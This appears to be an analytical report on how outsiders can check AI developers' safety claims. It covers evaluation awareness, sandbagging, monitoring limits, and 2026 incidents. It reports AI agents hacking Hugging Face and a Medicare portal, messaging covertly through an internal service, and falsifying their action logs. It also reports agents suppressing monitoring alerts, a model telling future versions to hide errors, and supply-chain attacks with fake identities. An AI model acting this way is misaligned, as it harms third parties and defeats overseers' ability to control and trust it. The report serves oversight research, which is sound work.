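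The institute asked Opus 5 to tell real conversations from artificial copies of them. According to the institute's findings in Anthropic's card, Opus 5 was right 95% of the time, compared with 88% for Mythos 5 and 72% for Opus 4.7. Guessing would give 50%. These figures aren't comparable with those for Opus 4.6, because the institute had since found prompts that brought out the ability better and raised every model's score. Its earlier tests had therefore also suffered from weak elicitation.

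Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) made the broadest measurement in *EvalDetectBench*. They asked 12 models to tell which of 746 conversations came from tests and which came from real use. A model's score is the chance that it will rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so a model that guesses gets 0.5. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

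Because Li and colleagues asked the models outright, they treat their results as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted. That is reasonable only if the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. The models' ratings also partly reflected differences that have little to do with testing. The identity of the model that wrote the real conversations explained about 11% of the variation in the ratings, and every model rated those written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most natural. The results are strong evidence that current models can often recognise a test, but they reveal little about how often models think about being tested or act on it.

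### What the developers answer

A common response is to leave a safety margin, as Anthropic did in its cautious treatment of CB-1. This protects against all three failures because the decision doesn't depend on a score. But Anthropic did not treat CB-2 the same way.

A company could instead leave a margin by setting its alarm at a score somewhat below the dangerous level. That would allow for small errors in elicitation or scoring, but it would not have been enough in the cases above, where DeepMind's score rose almost fivefold and METR's estimate rose by a factor of more than 20.

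Extra training addresses weak elicitation and sandbagging more directly. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained a set of models, some of which underperformed on certain tests, and a second team tried to identify those models but couldn't do so reliably. Better prompts did not reliably restore the lost performance, but training on a single correct answer restored it in every underperforming model.

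The same training sometimes raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score afterwards doesn't prove that a model was. This hardly matters to a company that wants to know how dangerous its model could be, because it needs the higher score either way. A more serious limitation is that Taylor and colleagues deliberately built the underperformance into their models, and a model that sandbags without being made to may be harder to train out of it. They also used tests with clear right answers, but a task that no one has yet done, such as designing a new kind of weapon, has no known correct answer to train on. Extra training also doesn't fix a bad scoring rule.

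Companies also look for sandbagging in the records of their tests. Anthropic sampled 850 transcripts from Opus 5's tests of dangerous capabilities, and an automated grader flagged 18 as possibly strange. In 16 of these, the model found a way to score more points but rejected it as cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol tends to do the opposite, so a score can depend on whether a model uses such shortcuts as well as on its skill. Anthropic saw no sign of sandbagging that would have changed its results. If the check would have caught every such case, finding none in 850 transcripts would mean a rate below about 0.4%.

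That condition is doubtful. Anthropic had made a similar check of 1,000 transcripts for Opus 4.6, and Mowshowitz objected in *Claude Opus 4.6* that it assumes a model hiding its abilities would reveal this in its visible reasoning. He reports Anthropic's view that a model might not always reveal it but would be unlikely never to. This is plausible for current models, but Opus 4.6 recognised tests far more often than it mentioned them, so the lack of any mention is weak evidence that a model hasn't recognised a test. Examining the model's internal workings would help, since that doesn't depend on what the model writes.

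Another response is to make tests harder to recognise. When the UK institute used more realistic scenarios, Opus 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in only 9.8% of runs on one evaluation and 2.8% on another. But when asked directly, the model could still tell those evaluations from real use, so the institute would not say with confidence that the model's good behaviour would carry over to real use. OpenAI has proposed taking real conversations, removing the last reply and having the new model write another. This addresses evaluation awareness in tests of ordinary behaviour, but it is much less useful for testing dangerous skills, because few ordinary conversations call for them.

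Developers can also cite how a model behaves in actual use. OpenAI found reasoning about scoring or oversight in about 0.01% of sampled conversations with its internal coding agents and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. Such records are the best check on whether good behaviour in tests was real, but they can't show that a model lacks a dangerous skill, because most users never ask the model to use one and safeguards stop many of those who do.

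Records of use have another weakness, which METR raised in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's internal monitoring had caught the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour. METR found this reassuring, because a company that notices such things would probably notice worse misbehaviour too. But METR added that it might worry more about a future model that showed much less misbehaviour, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks ordinary testing before release can't settle whether this has happened, because the evidence lies deep in the company's internal systems.

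## What the documents leave out about company practice

Even a perfect test of a finished model covers only the model. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during testing. Much of what went wrong had to do with how well the companies had sealed off their test environments, whether anyone was watching, what staff did with a warning, and who could order a halt. System cards contain little about these practices.

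### What model tests don't measure

Anthropic ran some of its hacking exercises with an outside firm, Irregular. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did, because the companies had misunderstood each other about the set-up. Neither noticed for months. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials from a real company and accessed a database with several hundred rows of its data, and Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic could have reported every score from these exercises accurately and readers still wouldn't have learned about the internet access, because Anthropic didn't know about it either.

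Companies also run models they never sell, and run the ones they do sell in other configurations. The agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July mostly used a research prototype that only a few OpenAI staff worked with. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the full hacking ability of its models. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI wrote that the tendency to attack infrastructure during the same exercise could fall more than 100-fold once it added the instructions and software that surround a model in ChatGPT. Someone who tested only the product could therefore miss nearly all of the behaviour that appeared inside the company. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI, who concluded from the year's incidents that the evaluations companies publish "maybe have not been representative" of how they have used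 their models.

Figures from internal monitoring have the same weakness. OpenAI's reassuring rate of about 0.01% for reasoning about scoring or oversight came from its internal coding agents. OpenAI has since acknowledged that its monitoring of models' written reasoning focused on such agents and covered research work, where the attack began, much less. A tiny percentage can also include serious events. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems in six of them, or about 0.004%.

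Model tests can still give a warning. The other model involved in the Hugging Face attack was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had often cheated in METR's tests in June. An outsider who knew that could have guessed that OpenAI needed strong barriers around its models, but could not have told from the tests whether it had them.

### The alert on 27 June

OpenAI's technical report also describes in unusual detail how the company handled its own warnings. On 12 May an agent in a training run couldn't reach a file it needed, so it left a note on Artifactory, an internal service that supplies software packages, asking other agents for the file. Other agents found the note and began leaving their own. By 26 May some agents had used the service to reach the internet, and around then an internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden access.

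On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to a run of ExploitGym, the test of exploit development, and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory the day before. A week later they overloaded it, and responders discovered only then how far the agents had got. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it with several security holes fixed, and resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet within about a day. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

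Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI largely concedes this but points out that the signs are clearer in hindsight. That's partly fair, since strange network traffic is less alarming in a hacking exercise than elsewhere. But the staff who investigated on 27 June identified the message board, and OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about it in early July. No test of a model could have revealed that the information hadn't reached them.

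These events are also a reason to be less reassured than METR was by OpenAI catching GPT-5.6 Sol cheating. OpenAI's staff noticed the agents' behaviour in June, but the run continued.

OpenAI now plans to clarify who may pause or terminate activity after an incident, which suggests this wasn't clear enough before. Under its new rules, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Perhaps it would have, but OpenAI made that judgement after it knew what to look for.

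### Who found out, and when

| Incident | When it happened | Who found it | When others learned of it | What the company's system card covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face found the intrusion; OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July | Hugging Face announced it on 16 July; OpenAI identified itself on 21 July | No card to be expected, as the main model was not meant for release |
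| Anthropic's misconfigured tests | From April | Anthropic, in a review it began on 23 July | Anthropic contacted the organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July | For Mythos 5, hacking scores and a "very low" risk from misalignment |
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | OpenAI, in a review it began after the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI emailed the government on 10 September, 84 days later; the prime minister announced it on 24 September | No card to be expected, as the model was unreleased |

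Hugging Face knew that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but not whose agent it was. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI discovered its connection to the attack three days later, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored.

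Thorsten Holz wrote in *Who checks what AI can do?*, an August editorial in *Science*, that people outside the companies had "no way to discover, reproduce, or verify" such events. This is slightly too strong for the Hugging Face attack, since the victim discovered the intrusion itself and had found an OpenAI server name in its records. An outsider might eventually have identified the culprit, but could not have learned that the agents had been exchanging messages since May or that OpenAI's staff had let a run continue.

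Holz's description fits Anthropic's incidents better. By the time it published, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic had the evidence in its own records for months but started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure, and then found all three incidents within about a day. It contacted the organisations fairly quickly, three days later.

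Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That reading is reasonable for a test in which the company had misinformed the model, but less convincing for the four runs in which Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. If Anthropic is mostly right, the danger came from a part of its work that tests of the model don't cover. Anyone who relied on its earlier "very low" rating for misalignment relied on a judgement Anthropic made without this evidence.

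The delay in the Medicare case was of a different kind. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents released to the Australian parliament, shows that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. So for at least 29 of the 84 days, OpenAI knew about the breach and had not told the government. It then emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email, so the government was responsible for part of the delay in reaching ministers.

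The harm appears to have been small. An agent researching medical spending got past the portal's restrictions and read some non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, was angrier about the late notice, and he also wanted to know why the government's systems had missed the breach (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)). At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company had learned that it is better to inform people "even with partial information" (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026)).

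### Six days inside OpenAI

Three outsiders got a much closer look at the Hugging Face attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August. They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000, for their analysis.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit and gave them about 285 records of agents' work, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps in early drafts, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more. They ended up with about 1,300 records, many millions of words or word fragments long, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They also interviewed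 nine OpenAI researchers, but could not run the main model.

They concluded that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had used the board, and that about 700 of these had joined the attack. Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, so they looked for a way to cheat. Some tried falsifying the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found such attempts in roughly 7% of the records, though only small and obvious ones.

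The investigators also judged that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers. In its own report, published the same day, OpenAI described the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Each account may be right about some of the agents, but the difference matters because an agent that studies the scorer is looking for a way to cheat on every task rather than just one. Readers have little evidence for deciding between the accounts, because OpenAI allowed the investigators to publish only thirty excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning.

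Three people could not read all this material in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages. The agents made mistakes, and some went unnoticed for a while. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart. Another described how an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent label, without making clear that this was deceptive. Mother Jones quotes Greenblatt's later comment that such outputs were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

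The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had. Their counts of messages and agents are probably more reliable than their account of the agents' motives, which depends more on interpretation. To check how complete their records were, they traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to the agents that wrote them, and estimated that they had records for the agents behind well over 95% of the board's relevant activity.

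The investigation's scope is the more serious limit for anyone interested in how OpenAI is run. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, almost all about the models and what they did. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs, as well as the warning signs in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of the 27 June decision. OpenAI says CrowdStrike, a security firm working for it, helped validate its key findings.

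According to The Decoder, METR itself thinks a full investigation should go further, tracing the behaviour to its causes in training and assessing whether the company's fixes would work, which could take weeks or months.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues stated that they had noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. One removal they noted concerned how the main model was trained and used. They also admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their findings. Such openness is rare among evaluators and is a reason to trust them, but the published wording is still likely to be somewhat gentler than a wholly independent investigator's.

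### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a state court in San Francisco. He alleges that the company endangered the public by developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that it misled people about this. His office told the Los Angeles Times that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). He wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up profits from the practices he objects to (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

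Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* quotes Bonta calling the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* describes the allegation as a loss of control over agents on more than 80 occasions during testing. The number alone doesn't show how many of these were serious. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that, according to Bonta's office, OpenAI has admitted to at least 80 incidents but has not answered detailed questions about them. No court has yet tested these claims.

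The allegation of deception is the most relevant to what outsiders can believe. Bonta's office says that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict controls and constant oversight. That assurance could be false even if every test score OpenAI has published is correct. Bonta also cites OpenAI's own report in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If agents can do this, a lack of alerts is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it seems.

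OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem every major AI developer has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar breaches, which supports his point about the industry but doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI's assurances were untrue. The complaint also disputes the company's openness, describing its replies to subpoenas as mostly public material, blog posts and redacted messages. If the case goes far enough for staff to testify under oath, as Tesla's engineer did about its video, outsiders may learn things OpenAI would not have volunteered.

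### How much credit the companies deserve

Most of what anyone knows about these incidents comes from the companies. Holz rightly credits them for reporting the breaches, and their admissions are easy to believe because they were so damaging. Anthropic searched its records although no victim had complained, then published findings that embarrassed it. OpenAI named itself as the source of the Hugging Face attack the day after making the connection, and later gave outside investigators more records than it had first planned.

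The documents contain much less about what companies have not disclosed. Reuters found that AI companies had often reported such breakouts weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. In September, OpenAI published a framework promising to lean towards disclosure even when it is unsure how much an incident matters. Outsiders can hold OpenAI to that promise only for incidents they learn about from another source.

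Actions that go against a company's commercial interests are better evidence. In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A company that ignored its own safety tests would not have done this, since delaying a leading model presumably loses it a lot of revenue.

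But a model withheld from release can still have access to the company's own networks. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release, and the one that got into the Medicare portal was also unreleased. OpenAI's pause in training that same month, its second in three months according to Gioino, is more relevant to this danger because it restricted the company's internal work. To judge how much protection such a pause offers, an outsider would need to know who ordered it and who can lift it.

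## What outside testers can learn from the model alone

Outsiders rarely see how a company runs its internal work, but they can often test its models. How much they learn depends on the access the company gives them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three main levels of access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. With *black-box* access, testers send requests and read the responses, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. *Grey-box* access also shows them some of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word, and lets them train the model further on their own examples. With *white-box* access, testers can see and change everything the model computes as it produces an answer.

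According to Charnock and colleagues, *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued that black-box tests are unreliable for finding *jailbreaks* (prompts that get past safeguards) and *backdoors* (hidden triggers for unwanted behaviour). Charnock and colleagues add that testers can try only a tiny share of possible requests, so their results depend heavily on which ones they think of. Casper worked on both papers, so neither independently supports the other.

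Black-box access covers several very different arrangements, which the table lists separately.

| What testers get | Claims they can check | Main security cost to the company | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public product | What users get, and whether safeguards hold | Almost none | What the model could do without its filters |
| Early access | The same claims, before release | Leaks about an unreleased product | Later changes to the model |
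| Safeguards switched off | That the model lacks a dangerous skill or stays within its instructions | Misuse or theft of an unprotected model | Why the model acted as it did |
| Visible reasoning | Whether a failure was a refusal or a lack of skill | Rivals could train on leaked reasoning | Anything the model doesn't write down |
| Internal activations or weights | Whether the model hides skills or recognises tests | Testers could work out its design or copy it | How the company trains and uses it |

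### What the public version of Fable 5 measured

Anyone with an account can check a claim about the product. If a company claims that its filters block a certain kind of request, one such request that gets through disproves the claim. Claims about the underlying model are much harder to check this way, as evaluators discovered with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

Anthropic's filters screened each request before it reached Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request went to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Through the programming interface most evaluators used, a flagged request failed unless the evaluator had turned on a similar fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how evaluators dealt with this.

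Artificial Analysis counted the answers that the older model, Opus 4.8, gave on roughly 8% of tasks, and published one blended score that put Fable 5 in first place. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one with the fallback and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Fable 5's score on the overall index hardly changed, from 75.14% with the fallback to 74.92% without it. But on GPQA Diamond, the science test, it fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and from second place to 94th. Opus 4.8 had therefore supplied about 40% of the correct answers credited to Fable 5 on that test.

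The higher GPQA score is close to what a customer would get in Anthropic's app, and the lower one is what a developer would get without the fallback. Neither measures the scientific knowledge in the model itself, which would matter most to a regulator worried about weapons.

Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, tried to separate the two models. This took some work because Anthropic's coding tool could switch models partway through a task and recorded the switch only in a separate log. On the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone, it scored 22.8%, close to GPT-5.5's 23.8% and well above Opus 4.8's 15.8%. This score is a better measure of the model, but it covers only tasks that the filters let through, and Fable 5 had refused about 35% of the test's tasks.

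ARC Prize, which runs a well-known set of reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic required every user to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days. ARC Prize didn't want to hand over its private questions, since a test soon becomes useless once it leaks.

Even a careful public test can quickly go out of date. Simula reports that a US export-control directive led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every user, and no outsider could repeat these tests during the shutdown. Anthropic also redesigned the filters for Fable 5.1, released in September, to allow searches for vulnerabilities in source code while still blocking the same risky exchanges as before.

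### A safeguard that users couldn't see

One of Fable 5's safeguards would have misled testers more seriously. According to the original system card of 9 June, which Willison quotes in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Anthropic would limit the model's effectiveness on requests aimed at developing advanced language models. The safeguard would "not be visible to the user", and Anthropic would not send the requests to another model.

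Fortune (2026) reported the next day that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected that a tool should either do what a user asks or tell the user that it won't. On 11 June, two days after the release, Anthropic recorded in the card's change log that it had changed the safeguard to send flagged requests to an Opus model, as it did for biology and cybersecurity. The revised card says users of Anthropic's apps will see which model answered, and developers will receive a reason for any refusal.

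Anthropic had disclosed the policy in the system card from the start, but had not planned to tell users when it affected them. Simula's complaint that Anthropic weakened the model without telling users was therefore right about the first version, but its published summary doesn't mention the later change.

A deliberately weakened answer is much worse for an evaluator than a visible refusal, because it looks like a lack of skill. The 0.03% figure is not very reassuring to an evaluator, because anyone testing whether Fable 5 could speed up AI research would have sent many requests of the kind Anthropic was targeting. Without the system card, that tester could easily have underestimated how good the model was at AI research.

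### The legal position of independent researchers

Researchers who test a public product may also break its terms of use. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) summarises a review of seven leading developers, none of which offered comprehensive protection for outside research. Their terms prohibited much safety testing, including jailbreaking models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to look for national security threats. Researchers risked losing their accounts or facing legal action. Some companies may have changed their terms since February 2025.

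People who look for flaws in ordinary software are better protected. Many companies promise not to pursue them, the field has norms for reporting flaws, and the US Department of Justice has safeguards for such research. The review proposed a similar *safe harbour* for AI, a commitment by developers not to punish good-faith testing. More than 350 researchers and advocates had called for one in an open letter in March 2024.

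A safe harbour needs a workable definition of good faith, because a real attacker can also claim to be doing research. It would still be an easy improvement, since it requires no new access and exposes no company secrets. The lack of new access also limits what it can achieve. A researcher with legal protection but only the public version of Fable 5 would have had the same trouble with its filters.

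### Early access and short deadlines

Testers who get early access to a model can warn the company in time for it to fix a problem or delay the release. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had early access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in 2025, which helped its staff understand how the system worked. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the staff later found two new vulnerabilities in the released product. At first they thought an attacker couldn't use either one. After further analysis, they combined the two with a technique for hijacking the agent, creating an attack that worked about half the time.

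If CAISI had needed to report after its first analysis, it would probably have called the flaws harmless. Many outside evaluators have had very little time. In 2025 they got about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. METR had longer with Opus 5.5, but its 10 business days were still only half of that.

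Charnock and colleagues explain that testers with three weeks or less can usually find obvious problems but can't design new tests or rerun failed ones. A longer window takes more of the company's staff time and may delay a release. It can also make the results less relevant, because the company may keep changing the model while the testers work. An evaluator could reduce this problem by repeating a few of its most important tests on the final version.

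### With the safeguards switched off

When a filtered model fails at a dangerous task, testers can't tell whether the filter stopped it or the model lacked the skill. Switching off the filters removes that doubt. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this with GPT-6 Astra before its release and published the results on 28 September.

AISI gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated security test and looked for attacks on software outside the test's scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a *supply-chain attack*, which plants malicious code in software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra also created fake identities to deceive developers. It still occasionally completed such an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only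 listed, local parts of the environment were in scope.

These results show that the model by itself doesn't reliably stay within its instructions. They don't mean that customers should expect an attack in 29.2% of sessions, because OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour. According to AISI, the main limitation is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and acted differently. It could have behaved better because it suspected a test, or worse because it thought nobody would be harmed. The comparison between models is more informative than the rate itself, though the models may differ in how often they notice a simulation.

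On 9 September, OpenAI changed its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to warn that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings. AISI has a similar problem because it drew on earlier incidents to decide what to look for. It acknowledges that finding kinds of failure no model has shown before remains an open problem.

Testing with unfiltered access can also support a company's claim. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can, given suitable tools and access, find new security holes in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. Such a warning may also serve as advertising, so independent evidence is valuable. In December, AISI published a test on a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened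 cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

This strongly supports the claim that Astra can work without guidance, but it gives weaker support to the claim about well-protected systems. The network was small and had no human defenders, AISI had turned off one important Windows protection, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes another outside test, on real software and hardware, in which Astra improved at the first three levels of difficulty but solved nothing at the highest.

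The December test also shows why short deadlines are becoming a bigger problem. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, so a tester with one week could complete only three such runs in sequence. Running several at once helps, but it doesn't give the tester time to learn from one run before designing the next.

Unfiltered tests can endanger people outside them. In another exercise, AISI ran seven models 122 times with internet access and without their cyber filters, to match the conditions of a capable human attacker. Some agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. OpenAI attributes two of these actions to GPT-5.6 Sol and points out that AISI hadn't explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet. AISI also considers this a possible contributing cause. It disclosed the incident and has since changed its security.

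A company could reasonably cite this incident when refusing to hand over an unfiltered model. But OpenAI and Anthropic had similar failures in their own tests that summer, so keeping such work inside the company is not obviously safer. The incident is a better argument for requiring everyone to use secure test environments.

### Reading the model's reasoning

The model's written reasoning can change how testers interpret what it did. In AISI's September test, Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A tester who saw only the messages might have blamed the ambiguous reply, but the model looks more at fault to someone who has also read its reasoning.

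A model's reasoning text can also show that it refused a task it could do, which would otherwise look like a lack of skill. Companies have a commercial reason to protect this text, because a competitor could use it to train its own model. Fable 5's filters already screen for attempts to copy the model this way.

AISI looked for cheating in its tests and found that every model it examined had tried it. The cheating often didn't appear in the models' reasoning, and asking them about it didn't reliably reveal it. A plan to cheat in a model's reasoning is therefore strong evidence of a problem, but finding no such plan is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

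### Looking inside the model

Some grey-box tools would help with problems that more black-box testing can't solve. Ruling out a success rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 failed attempts, but a tester who can see the model's probabilities can sometimes calculate the chance of a particular short answer directly. This is less useful for long tasks, which a model can complete in many different ways. Outsiders who were allowed to train the model could also use the method that restored hidden skills in every underperforming model in Taylor and colleagues' experiment.

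The security risk is greater at this level. Testers can use a model's probabilities to infer details of its design, and with white-box access they might reconstruct some of its weights. Charnock and colleagues think companies can control most of this risk by keeping the model on their own servers or by having testers work on site. They consider grey-box access "clearly within reach" because companies have already offered many parts of it, such as extra training and access to the probabilities, though often in separate arrangements and some years ago. This doesn't show that any outside evaluator has had full grey-box access.

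Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, argues that companies should give outside testers deeper access to their models, because black-box tests of behaviour lose their value when models can recognise them. Its best example comes from Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview. The model mentioned that it might be in a test 0.8% of the time, while its internal activations showed signs of unspoken awareness 6.5% of the time. An outsider who read only the reasoning would have missed most of these cases.

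Apollo also cites its experiment with OpenAI's o3, in which deleting remarks about being tested from the model's reasoning raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. Standard black-box access would not have let the researchers edit the reasoning.

It therefore asks for access to activations and for *steering*, suppressing the internal patterns linked to tests so that the model acts as if the situation were real. It also proposes that outside evaluators get the same access as the company's own testers, or an equivalent, unless the company can show that they don't need it. This last proposal seems the easiest to defend, because if Anthropic relies on steering to support a safety claim, outsiders can't properly check the claim without being able to steer the model too.

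Apollo has an interest in its recommendation because it would receive the access itself. The Mythos Preview figures come from Anthropic's own staff, so they show that looking inside a model can reveal something, but not that outsiders would find more than the company did. The 6.5% figure also depends on interpretation. Nobody has an independent record of when the model recognised a test, so the true rate could be higher or lower. Suppressing one internal pattern may also affect others, which makes it harder to tell why the model's behaviour changed.

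Outside evaluators have little direct experience that could settle these doubts. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues found that none had yet tried white-box testing on a closed commercial model, though their survey covered only public information and may have missed private arrangements. Most of their evidence for the benefits of white-box testing came from models whose weights anyone can download.

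Companies can also tell testers more without giving them more access to the model. OpenAI once assured METR that its findings did not contradict OpenAI's own internal results. Such an assurance poses almost no security risk to the company, but the evaluator has to take it on trust. With full test records, evaluators could check it, and details of the training data would help them decide which skills to test. Charnock and colleagues found no leading company that had disclosed more than basic information about its training data to evaluators.

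Even an outsider with a complete copy of a model's weights would learn little about how the company operates. For example, they could not tell from the weights that OpenAI's staff had let a run continue after the alert on 27 June, or that Anthropic's test environment was connected to the internet.

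## Evaluators working inside the companies

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works inside a company and can see its internal systems and documents or talk to its staff. Such an evaluator can provide evidence about the company's conduct as well as its models.

OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol began during its training to leave instructions for future versions of itself, advising them to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Someone testing the released model might notice that it conceals mistakes, but would have trouble finding out why. An embedded evaluator could check the training records to see whether attempts that hid an error had scored better than honest ones. If so, OpenAI had been rewarding concealment by accident. The evaluator could also test earlier checkpoints to find roughly when the behavior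 began, check monitoring logs for how often OpenAI's software had flagged it, and ask staff what they did about the flags.

Staff can also point out what the records don't cover. "They help you find your blind spots," Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio).

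The incidents of summer 2026 made the case for embedding evaluators much stronger. Pre-launch testing would have missed the main model in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never meant to release it. Even a perfect test of Anthropic's models could not have revealed that the company's test environment was set up wrongly.

Apollo Research has designed its new assessment at OpenAI to address this gap. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the four claims Apollo will examine: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. Tests of a finished model provide direct evidence on the second claim and partial evidence on the fourth. Checking the first and third requires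 records that only the company has. According to UA.News, Apollo will receive code, datasets and the results of training runs, including rewards, and will be able to query intermediate checkpoints.

### METR's study of four companies

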